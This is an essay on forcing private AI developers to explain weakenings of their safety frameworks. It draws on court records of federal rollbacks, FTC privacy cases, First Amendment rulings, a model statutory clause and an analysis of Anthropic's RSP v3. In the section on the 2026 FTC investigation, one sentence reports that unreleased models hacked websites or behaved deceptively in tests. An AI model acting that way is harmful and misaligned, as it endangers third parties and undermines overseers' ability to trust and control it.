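The rules challenged in court aren't a random sample. Opponents challenged only about 20 percent of the Biden administration's major rules through 2023. Notice & Comment also reports that they challenged 76 percent of EPA's major rules but 18 percent of the health department's. Lawyers with limited budgets presumably prefer cases they expect to win. So a 16 percent win rate doesn't mean that five out of six rollbacks failed, since many never reached a judge.

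The result also depends on who counts the cases. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases* describes a win rate in environmental cases that changes with the choice of lawsuits. Davis Noll's institute had filed briefs against some of the rules it tracked. But she publishes her definitions, and her main result holds after the obvious adjustments.

Agencies' results hardly improved for later rules, which counts against another possible explanation, that inexperienced officials rushed out sloppy work early in the term. When rules are ordered by date, the cumulative win rate reached 25 percent in the spring of 2019 and slipped back to 23 percent by the end of the term. The very low win rate for postponements does fit the explanation, but agencies were still skipping comment periods and giving poor reasons in later rules.

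That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that officials learn to reason better by losing in court. Glicksman and Hammond (2018) point out in *The Administrative Law of Regulatory Slop and Strategy* that modern administrative law relies heavily on agencies responding to judges, but these agencies seem to have responded little. However, the administration finished many of its largest rollbacks in its last year, and courts hadn't yet decided most of the challenges to them. Davis Noll's count therefore leaves out some of the rollbacks that agencies had spent longest preparing.

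Judges' politics clearly mattered. The agencies won 45 percent of their cases before Republican-appointed judges (or panels with a majority of them) and 16 percent before Democratic appointees. The gap was about as wide in disputes over an agency's reasons. But even before Republican appointees, the agencies did worse than earlier studies would suggest. Those studies had found agencies winning around two-thirds of cases or more before judges from the president's own party. The agencies won 23 cases and lost 23 when a Trump appointee heard the case, alone or on a panel.

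The outcome for an AI company might therefore depend heavily on who reviews its explanation. But the agencies' record is hard to blame on hostile judges, because friendly ones also ruled against them more than half the time.

### What became of the rules

Sometimes filing a lawsuit was enough to save a rule. In March 2017 the Energy Department postponed efficiency standards for ceiling fans. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued ten days later, and in May the department dropped the delay without a court ruling. This is one of the clearest cases of prevention in the record, although agencies can have other reasons for changing course. After EPA ended a pandemic policy of relaxed enforcement in 2020, its general counsel said the decision "had nothing to do with" a pending lawsuit.

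The next example didn't need a lawsuit. In 2015 EPA limited pollution from home wood heaters, estimating that the benefits would exceed the costs by $3 billion to $7 billion. It proposed giving the industry more time in 2018 and again in 2020, but never finished the change. Davis Noll thinks EPA couldn't find an explanation that would justify the extra asthma and early deaths. Her view is plausible, though she infers it from the numbers, not from EPA's internal discussions. If she is right, the 2015 estimate protected the rule because officials would have had to address it to justify weakening the rule.

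The Federal Highway Administration needed two attempts to remove a rule on measuring greenhouse gas emissions from highway traffic. It suspended the rule in 2017, but environmental groups sued, and in September it agreed to end the suspension. It then repealed the rule through the ordinary rulemaking process the following May, and nobody challenged the repeal in court. The lawsuit over the suspension kept the rule in effect for eight months and gave the public a chance to comment, but it didn't prevent the repeal. The agency may also have given better reasons the second time, though no court reviewed them, and its critics may not have sued because they had more important rules to fight.

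The Interior Department's attempt to drop limits on natural gas leaks gives better evidence about the effect of requiring reasons. The Obama administration had estimated that the limits would bring benefits of $209 million to $403 million a year. In 2017 Interior postponed them without weighing the benefits the public would lose, and a judge in California struck down the delay. The next year Interior repealed most of the limits. This time it calculated the lost benefits, but made them look smaller by counting only climate damage inside the United States.

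Another California ruling struck down the repeal in 2020, partly because economists had rejected that way of counting. The first loss had at least pushed Interior from saying nothing about the benefits to publishing a figure that experts could check, which was an improvement even though the figure was bad. The limits' defenders had now won twice, but they could still lose the limits. Later in 2020 a judge in Wyoming struck down the original rule in a separate lawsuit, and the appeal was still pending the following year.

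Interior successfully repealed its rules on fracking, the use of high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas from rock. A federal court found evidence in the record to support Interior's new view of the environmental effects and allowed it to put more weight on reducing costs. The duty to explain wasn't meant to prevent a change that Interior could support.

Elections settled some of the largest disputes. EPA announced in August 2017 that it was reconsidering its emissions standards for cars. It proposed in 2018 to stop tightening them, but didn't publish the final rule until April 2020. The lawsuits were still pending when President Biden took office, and his administration replaced the weakened standards with stricter ones. Preparing an explanation that might survive in court probably took up part of the time before the final rule, but so did the engineering and the negotiations between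 two agencies. Hot Air argues that many of Trump's changes were short-lived because he lost re-election after one term.

Delay can just as easily help the side that wants to loosen a rule. In 2024 EPA limited carbon emissions from power plants, and opponents sued. The appeals court in Washington heard the case on a fast schedule that December. E&E News' *Court pauses power plant climate rule case at EPA's request* describes how the court agreed in early 2025 to postpone its decision at the new administration's request. EPA repealed most of the limits in September 2026.

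An agency can also keep a rule from working without ever winning the argument about it. A 2016 EPA rule required landfills to release less methane. What followed took up the rest of Trump's term:

1. On May 31, 2017, one day after states' plans for the landfills were due, EPA suspended the rule for 90 days. Environmental groups sued, and the suspension ended.
2. EPA then did little to carry out the rule, and in 2018 it told states that it didn't plan to prioritize reviewing their plans.
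3. Several states sued, and in 2019 a judge gave EPA a deadline.
4. EPA didn't appeal. It issued a new rule that moved the deadline, and asked the judge to reopen the case. He refused, but an appeals court reversed him.
5. When Trump left office in January 2021, the requirements were still on hold, and a lawsuit against the new delay was still pending.

Some of these episodes would count as losses for EPA in a tally. But for more than three years, landfills released methane that the rule was meant to reduce, and no later judgment could undo those emissions.

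### The second term

The best-known figures for Trump's second term cover lawsuits against the administration in general, not rollbacks specifically. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reports that, of more than 400 lawsuits Law360 reviewed, the administration had won 83 and lost 150 by January 12, 2026. But more than three-quarters of the suits concerned federal funding, immigration, federal employment or civil rights, according to Stern, a legal analyst at the Association of American Universities. Most of these have little to do with whether an agency explained the repeal of a safety rule.

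Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard* comes closer, since it tracks suits over environmental policy. But it combines suits over rollbacks with suits over canceled grants and demands for public documents. It also includes rulings on whether to put a policy on hold, so a victory on the scorecard may be temporary.

The administration's preferred legal arguments for its repeals are riskier than other strategies, according to Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025). If a court agrees that Congress never allowed a rule, a later president can't simply restore it. But early figures from Dobkin and colleagues suggest that the government now wins about half of its disputes over what a statute means, down from about 70 percent before the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on such questions in *Loper Bright*.

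The government has done much better at the Supreme Court, where Stern puts the share of favorable rulings at roughly 85 percent. Some of these rulings were emergency orders that let a policy go ahead while the lawsuit continued. In July 2025, for example, the Court suspended a district judge's order that the Education Department take back laid-off employees and stop dismantling itself. The Court gave no explanation, and the department kept shrinking. The same month, the justices let more than 20 departments and agencies continue operating with reduced staff.

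The employees may eventually win, but by then many will have found other jobs, and a judge can't easily rebuild an office that has been empty for two years. A successful challenge to the reasons for a change is much less useful if the change has already happened.

### The endangerment finding

The most important current test is EPA's repeal of its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. A 2007 Supreme Court decision requires EPA to regulate these gases from new vehicles if it makes such a finding. On February 12, 2026, EPA withdrew the finding and repealed all of its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Six days later, 17 health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the appeals court in Washington (Johansson, 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*), and 18 young activists filed a separate challenge.

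The dispute is partly about what the Clean Air Act requires and partly about EPA's explanation. EPA said that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile." On July 29, a large group of states, cities and environmental organizations asked the court to pause the case for 30 days because of how EPA had supported this claim. EPA's proposal had relied on a draft report from a small group of climate skeptics. According to the motion, quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), the final rule instead used a new analysis, with data and methods that EPA had never shown the public.

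If the challengers' account is accurate, their complaint is serious, because nobody could comment on the analysis EPA ended up using. Menton, who supports the repeal, calls the complaint "beyond trivial" and suspects the challengers of stalling. They may welcome the delay. The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that observers expect the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may be friendlier to EPA. If the justices haven't ruled by January 2029, a new president could reverse the repeal before they do.

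The case has moved slowly. In April the court set deadlines only for preliminary motions (Menton, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). Six months after the first filing, it still hadn't scheduled the main written arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). The court had not issued a final decision by December 8. So far the duty to explain has given the challengers an argument, but it hasn't kept the standards in place.

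### A duty with no court behind it

Agencies in Trump's first term had to explain their decisions and knew that judges might review the explanations, yet they went ahead with poor ones. A developer that only has to publish its reasons would have even less to fear. In the ceiling fan case, the Energy Department had to justify its delay from the start but retreated only after someone sued. If drafters provide no way to reject a bad explanation, there will probably be few retreats like that.

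Legal Planet's *Creating an Anti-Rollback Playbook* (2025) argues that opponents of a rollback are more than halfway to winning if they can force the administration into ordinary rulemaking, where it must give scientific and economic reasons. This depends on having a way to force it, such as a court that can restore the old rule. If no court can do the same to an AI developer, someone else would need the power to hold the developer to its old commitment until it had properly explained the change.

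Delay would also be less useful with a company, because it has no scheduled election that might replace its leaders with people who prefer the old commitment. A few extra weeks could still give outsiders time to find a mistake, but only if the developer waits before acting.

Of the three benefits, better reasons seem the easiest to achieve without a court. Any economist could challenge Interior's figure for climate damage as soon as the department published it. The wood heater rule also supports making developers publish the evidence behind a safeguard when they adopt it, so that critics can later hold them to a specific number.

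Even that wouldn't stop a developer from giving a slightly different reason for each new delay, as EPA did with landfills. A reviewer who treated each delay as a separate case might never catch up. She would need to look at the whole series and ask whether the safeguard had ever been in use.

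## Writing an explanation duty for private AI developers

Anyone who wants to hold a private company to its old commitments until it explains a change must first show why it owes an explanation. Federal agencies owe reasons because they use power that Congress gave them, and people who dislike an agency's rules usually can't opt out of them. An AI company spends its own money, and its safety framework binds nobody else. It may seem odd to demand a good reason for withdrawing a promise when the company didn't need one to make it. Critics can stop buying the company's products, and legislators who think the promise mattered can turn it into law.

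### Why a private company might owe reasons

English courts sometimes review the decisions of private bodies that do a public job. The leading case is *Datafin* (1987). The Panel on Take-overs and Mergers wrote and applied the rules for company takeovers in London, although no statute had created it and it had no contract with the firms it policed. Datafin was bidding for a printing company and complained to the Panel that a rival bidder had broken the rules. The Panel disagreed, so Datafin went to court. The Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel's decisions because of the work it did, even though its power didn't come from a statute. The government had chosen to rely on the Panel instead of regulating takeovers directly. Datafin still lost, because the judges found nothing wrong with how the Panel had handled its complaint.

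English judges have limited this idea. The Jockey Club, which ran British racing, disqualified the Aga Khan's winning horse from the 1989 Oaks over a failed drug test, and he asked the courts to review the decision. The Court of Appeal refused because the club's power over him came from his agreement to its rules, and because the government hadn't made the club part of any system of public control.

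A purely voluntary safety framework would probably fail the English test too, since the company regulates only itself. The argument that a framework passes is stronger in California, where the legislature decided that large developers should have thresholds and safeguards but let each company choose its own. This arrangement is fairly close to the British government's reliance on the Panel.

The American law professor Jody Freeman argued more broadly in *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003) that a government relying on private companies can use regulation, contracts and its budget to make them accept duties that normally bind public bodies, such as openness and fair procedure. Her argument best fits a company that runs a prison or delivers a public service. A developer isn't doing the state's work when it trains a model, so the argument applies mainly when a government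 buys the model or relies on the developer's own rules.

AI developers can endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and American law already gives private companies duties for this reason. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but it still breached the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. They argue that courts could likewise judge AI developers by what is reasonable, not just by what is usual. A negligence case normally comes after someone has been harmed, whereas an explanation duty makes the developer say why it is dropping a safeguard while there is still time to keep it.

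A weakness of this reply is that the risk comes from the model, not from the company's change of mind. A developer that never promised any testing may impose a bigger risk than one that promised four weeks and cut it to two. By itself, the argument supports requiring safeguards directly. An explanation duty is a second-best measure while legislators don't yet know which safeguards to require.

A change to a developer's framework deserves attention of its own partly because the developer has benefited from the promises in it. Developers publish these frameworks partly to reassure customers, recruits and legislators, so it is fair to ask them to explain why they are taking a promise back. A company could reply that it always reserved the right to make changes. That is a good reason not to hold it to the promise forever, but a weaker reason to excuse it from explaining the change.

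### Where the duty could come from

A statute would be the strongest basis for an explanation duty. A legislature can make a developer wait before acting on a change, give a reviewer access to the developer's records, and keep the old safeguard in force. California and New York could build on the duties they already impose by defining what counts as a justification and giving someone the power to reject a bad one.

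New York's new AI office might be able to act sooner under its power over reporting and publication. That power probably doesn't also let the office block a change, since a developer could argue that such a rule controls its conduct, not its reporting. The office could sensibly regulate the contents of explanations first and ask the legislature for the rest.

A license condition would be more forceful, because a company that broke it could lose the right to operate, but legislators would have to create a licensing system first. Kierans and colleagues suggest a milder approach based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents. A federal body would certify developers' safety documentation and other practices, and a cap on their liability would encourage them to take part. The cap might well attract companies, but it would not limit the harm from a disaster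 and could leave victims with less compensation.

A government could also put the duty in its contracts, as Freeman's argument suggests. An agency that buys a model could require the developer to explain any weakening of its safety commitments during the contract. But the agency may itself want fewer restrictions, as the Department of War did with Claude.

### What the FTC does about changed promises

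Consumer-protection law could be used without new legislation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has done so when companies changed their privacy policies. Privacy policies resemble safety frameworks in that the company writes them and may want to rewrite them once they become inconvenient.

The first such case concerned Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading products. Gateway promised on its website not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to give anyone information about children under 13. According to the FTC, it began renting customers' names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers in April 2003, along with their children's age ranges and sex. In June it rewrote its privacy policy to allow sharing. It didn't contact existing customers or mark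 the change on its website, and until July 1 it kept renting out information it had collected under the old promise.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) sets out three charges:

- Gateway deceived customers when it said it wouldn't share their information.
- It acted unfairly when it applied the new policy to information it already had. The FTC alleged that this was likely to cause customers substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed it.
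- It deceived customers again by promising to notify them of material changes and then not doing so.

Gateway settled without admitting a violation. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the data and agreed to get customers' consent before applying any future material change in its privacy policy to information it had already collected. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau.

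In February 2024 the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI companies. It warned that a company may break the law if it starts training AI on its customers' data and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

The third Gateway charge would carry over to safety frameworks most easily. A developer that promised to announce every change to its framework in advance and then made one silently would be doing something very close to what Gateway did. The unfairness charge is harder to adapt. Gateway had already taken its customers' information when it changed its rules, but a developer that decides to test its next model less is changing its rules before they apply to that model. The FTC would have a better case if a hospital had paid for a year's access to a model because the developer promised daily monitoring, and the developer stopped monitoring after three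 months.

Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt aren't the developer's customers, and a small chance of a catastrophe may not count as a "likely" injury to consumers. More important for a drafter, Gateway had to give notice and get consent, but it did not have to explain why it changed its policy. A developer could satisfy the FTC by prominently announcing that it had weakened a commitment, without giving a reason.

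### The 2026 investigation

The FTC is now investigating AI developers, though not specifically over changes to safety frameworks. News of the investigation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, seeking documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

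Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC was still gathering evidence then. The investigation could produce a case about a changed safety promise if documents about safeguards and marketing show that a company quietly abandoned something it had advertised.

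A drafter shouldn't rely on the FTC's unfairness power. *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Privacy Security Academy, 2026) reports that Republican officials tend to use the power sparingly and that only two of the FTC's five seats were filled in April 2026. Such a general power also lets an administration choose whom to pursue. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs a White House group on AI, and Anthropic warned investors to expect a disproportionate share of government scrutiny. A specific duty that applies to every large developer would make selective enforcement easier to spot.

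State attorneys general can bring consumer-protection cases too. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

### Compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish something can violate the First Amendment, because the government generally can't force people to say things. Courts are more lenient when the law requires factual information connected with a commercial transaction. On November 9, 2026, the federal appeals court in San Francisco made that distinction in a case about two California climate laws, which business groups had sued to block (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

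One law, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. The other, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains how a divided panel treated the different requirements:

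| What the company must publish | How strictly the court reviewed it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech | Constitutional |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others it doesn't control | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
| Its assessment of climate-related financial risk | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |

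Under intermediate scrutiny, California had to show that the reports would directly advance a substantial interest. Strict scrutiny required it to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, which is much harder. The risk report requirement failed because companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court considered these subjective, value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject.

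An explanation for weakening a safeguard contains both kinds of speech. The old wording, the test scores and the date of the decision are facts about the company's own operations. The company's view that the remaining risk is acceptable looks more like the climate assessments. A law that requires only a "justification" may therefore be easier to challenge than one that requires answers to a longer list of factual questions, because a company can argue that the state is making it defend a position on AI risk.

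A drafter can reduce the danger by asking the company for the reasons it acted on and the evidence it had. The company would then report how it made its decision, and could still write that it considers the whole risk exaggerated. The court that approved the emissions reports noted that no company had to attach moral significance to its emissions or endorse California's policies. This wording isn't certain to work, since an honest reason for removing a biological safeguard will nearly always include a prediction.

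The ruling also suggests that legislators should gather evidence of both the problem and the law's likely effect before they pass it. California argued that it needed to stop companies from misleading the public about their environmental record, but the court found too little evidence that companies routinely did so. It accepted another of the state's interests partly because studies had found that mandatory reporting cut these emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. Stelling and colleagues' examples of unexplained retreats by xAI and Google DeepMind would help a legislature show that there is a problem. Showing that an explanation duty would reduce the danger is harder, given the agencies' mixed record.

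A drafter should also state in the law that if a court strikes down one requirement, the others stay in force. The appeals court sent the climate case back for a ruling on whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the part about other companies' emissions. If it can't, California may lose the lawful part too.

These are preliminary rulings about who is likely to win, and the climate case could still go to the Supreme Court. A lawsuit over AI disclosure has also produced only a preliminary ruling. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal found that the law probably doesn't violate the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026)). xAI has appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute,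 a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports a relaxed standard for laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public.

A legislature could also reduce the First Amendment problem by forbidding a developer to drop a safeguard until a reviewer has seen the evidence. Similarly, the appeals court observed that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. This approach shifts the focus from what the developer publishes toward what it does, though a court would still examine any publication requirement.

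### Secrets, complaints and vague promises

xAI also argues that AB 2013 forces it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A developer would have a stronger argument against publishing its full test results than against publishing a summary of its training data. The usual answer is to have two versions, with a confidential one for the reviewer. California already lets developers redact what they publish, but a drafter should add that no redaction may hide which commitment became weaker. The reviewer should also be able to order the company to restore text that it removed without a good reason.

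If only the attorney general can enforce the duty, valid complaints may go unpursued, but if anyone can sue, rivals may use the duty to delay each other's products. The judges in *Datafin* similarly worried that a company fighting a takeover could sue just to gain time. They expected courts normally to let the Panel's decision take effect and, if necessary, declare afterward that it was wrong. A later ruling works tolerably for a takeover, but it is useless once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights.

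A reasonable compromise is to let anyone complain to the reviewer but allow only the reviewer to stop a change. The reviewer would have to answer any complaint that identifies something specific, such as a test the company ran but didn't mention. She could reject the rest in one sentence.

A developer that avoids the duty by promising very little is harder to deal with, because a legislature can set minimum contents for a framework but can't foresee every useful promise. Kierans and colleagues offer companies a reason to promise more, arguing that thorough documentation can reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. A cautious lawyer might advise the opposite, because a record of a safeguard and its later removal would help a plaintiff. Both could be right about different companies, since whether documentation helps or hurts a developer depends on how good its reasons were for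 removing the safeguard.

Companies would also have a strong incentive to weaken their frameworks just before the duty took effect. To discourage this, the legislature could require each developer to explain, when the law takes effect, any loosening of its framework since the day the bill was introduced.

### A model clause

The clause below would fit into a state law like California's. "The Office" means whichever public body reviews explanations.

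> A developer loosens its safety framework if it changes, reinterprets, suspends or stops following it to do something the framework forbade or skip something it required. Before doing so, the developer must publish the old and new commitments, the reasons it acted on, the evidence it holds for and against the change, and the alternatives it considered, including keeping the old commitment. It must also publish when someone first proposed the change, any planned product the old commitment would delay, and the effect on people it knows relied on the commitment. Anyone may comment for 21 days, and the developer must then publish answers to all significant points. The Office may read all relevant records and has 14 days from the answers to block the change if the explanation is incomplete or the evidence does not reasonably support the change. Otherwise the change may take effect. If keeping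 a commitment would cause serious harm, the developer may suspend it immediately and must tell the Office within 24 hours. The suspension ends after 45 days unless the developer has completed the publication, comment and review steps above. A loosening that breaches this section has no effect, and the developer must restore the old commitment and may owe up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue.

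Each part involves a choice that another drafter might reasonably make differently:

| Part | Choice made | Main alternative | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Any loosening, including a new reading or a skipped step | Only "material" changes | A company can too easily decide that a change isn't material. |
| 2. Contents | A list of facts, evidence and actual reasons | A general "justification" | Outsiders can check a list, and it may be safer under the First Amendment. |
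| 3. Timing | Comments and answers come first | The company explains within 30 days of acting | Nobody can recall published weights. |
| 4. Reviewer | A public office that can block the change | An auditor who only reports on it | Publicity alone may not make a company retreat. |
| 5. Emergency | The company acts first, for a limited time | The Office must agree first | A test that leaks dangerous information can't wait for permission. |
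| 6. Consequence | The old commitment returns, with a fine that grows with the company | A fixed fine | A large developer could treat a fixed fine as the price of the change. |

The clause would delay any ordinary loosening by at least 35 days, plus the time the developer takes to answer comments. This delay is a problem when a company is replacing a bad safeguard with a better one. The company can lessen the problem by running both for a few weeks, since adding a safeguard doesn't trigger the duty.

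The fourth part gives the Office the most room for abuse. An official could reject every piece of evidence out of dislike for AI companies, or accept anything out of admiration for them. The word "reasonably" is meant to limit the Office as arbitrary-and-capricious review limits a judge. The Office should have to publish its reasons for blocking a change, and the company should be able to appeal to a court. The Office should also explain why it allowed a disputed change, so that critics can tell whether it examined the evidence or ran out of time.

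Whether the clause works will depend heavily on how the law defines "safety framework." OpenAI and Anthropic already keep separate documents for legal compliance, so a definition that covers only those could miss promises in their voluntary policies. Covering every published policy on catastrophic risk would close that gap, but some companies might then stop publishing voluntary policies. An intermediate definition would cover a voluntary policy only if the company cites it to customers, investors or officials as evidence that its models are safe. The company could still publish tentative ideas without having to explain each revision, but it would have to explain why it weakened any promise it had used to win trust.

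## A worked example: Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to hold back any model it couldn't make safe enough. It published unusually extensive reasons for the change, which makes this a good case for trying out the tests courts apply to agencies.

### The promise and its escape clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels." The policy required a stronger set of safeguards at each capability threshold. By 2026 Anthropic had reached the set called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), designed mainly to stop ordinary criminals from stealing a model and to stop people with basic scientific training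 from using one to make weapons.

Anthropic promised that if a model needed ASL-3 protections and the company couldn't provide them in time, it would use temporary measures that were just as protective. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model of similar or greater ability until the security safeguards were ready.

The next set of safeguards, ASL-4, would have had to protect models from theft by governments. Anthropic hadn't worked out the details, but it promised to do so before training or deploying a model that needed those safeguards. Since Anthropic had already met ASL-3, the promise to pause mattered mostly for ASL-4 and beyond.

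The promise had an exception in a footnote. If a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangering the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, notes that the original 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency." Anthropic widened the exception in the second version.

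### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards the company will adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but protection against theft by governments is now an industry recommendation, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with an extremely capable model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, so it must match them. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether either condition is met.

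Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what the others are doing, the default is now to continue rather than to stop.

In return, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it says are "not hard commitments." It also added a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models, including some that only its own staff use. If the company goes ahead with a risky model partly because its rivals are just as dangerous, it must explain the comparison and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Williams and Freund write that no other leading developer explains such decisions in a structured way.

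### Whether Anthropic admitted the reversal

Anthropic wrote in the new policy's introduction that its approach "represents a change from our previous RSP" and described the old commitment to keep risk at acceptable levels. That is probably enough to pass the *Fox* test. But the introduction mentions pausing only in a hypothetical about a developer that stops while others continue, so readers have to infer what happened to the pause commitment.

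Anthropic didn't mention pausing in its announcement. It wrote that it was choosing to "restructure" the policy. TIME reported that the company was dropping its "central pledge." Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, however, said he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn."

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was much plainer in a blog post that Williams and Freund quote, calling the move away from pausing "the biggest change of RSP v3." But even he described the old commitments as "implied," which understates them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a sentence from the 2023 policy that committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind.

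The change log was the least helpful source. In it, Anthropic called version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and linked to the announcement. Its website has marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for the versions since 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself. A marked-up copy of a total rewrite might have been unreadable, but Anthropic could easily have written a one-page list of the promises it had dropped.

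### Three reasons and their evidence

Anthropic's first reason, for which it gave decent evidence, was that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't show that the danger is low, but passing them doesn't show that the danger is high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The announcement included no figures from the trial.

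Later events support this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model didn't meet its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, though Anthropic wasn't certain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that both statements can be true because Anthropic based the one to investors on the models it expects to build.

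But ambiguity is a poor reason for dropping the pause. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It followed that approach in 2025 when it activated ASL-3. It had also foreseen the problem, warning in a footnote of a "substantial period" when it might be unable to rule out a risk even though the model wasn't demonstrably close to the threshold. Anthropic actually argued that its uncertainty caused a different problem, by making it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

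The second reason was the political climate. Anthropic wrote that governments now cared more about competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level. It cited no source for this, but readers could easily check the claim against the news. It also counted the new laws in California, New York and the EU among the policy's successes, so the climate wasn't uniformly hostile. Anthropic also has some influence over the climate, and Williams and Freund think that by its own logic the company should have been pushing harder for regulation.

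The third reason was that no single company could achieve the safeguards for more powerful models. Anthropic quoted a report by RAND, a research organization, that calls its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible." But the next standard Anthropic would have needed was the old ASL-4 security standard, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, one level below SL5. Anthropic offered no evidence in the announcement that SL4 was out of reach. It wrote only that the stronger safeguards "might prove outright impossible" without collective action.

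Anthropic also failed to address its statement in version 2.2 that the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning." It may have meant only the ASL-3 safeguards. But if Anthropic had changed its view of what was feasible, its new view contradicted an earlier finding, and *Fox* calls for a fuller explanation of that kind of change.

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had recognized from the start that it might be unable to provide some later safeguards alone. Justice Breyer would have asked why that was a reason to drop the promise in 2026 but not to avoid making it in 2023. Anthropic answers that it had hoped governments would be helping by then. That is a real change of circumstances, but it makes the third reason depend heavily on the second.

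In the policy itself, Anthropic combined these points into an argument about collective action. If careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen." A prediction can be a good enough reason when an experiment isn't possible. But Anthropic also described its old commitment as applying "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. That was inaccurate, because the footnote let it lower its safeguards in almost exactly the situation it feared. A reviewer would want to know why the footnote wasn't enough, and Anthropic didn't explain.

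### Alternatives and unexplained changes

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last. They argue that using the exception would have tempted the company to claim it was adding only a little risk even when it was adding a lot. This is a good argument, but Anthropic didn't make it in the policy or the announcement, so a court following *Chenery* wouldn't give the company credit for it.

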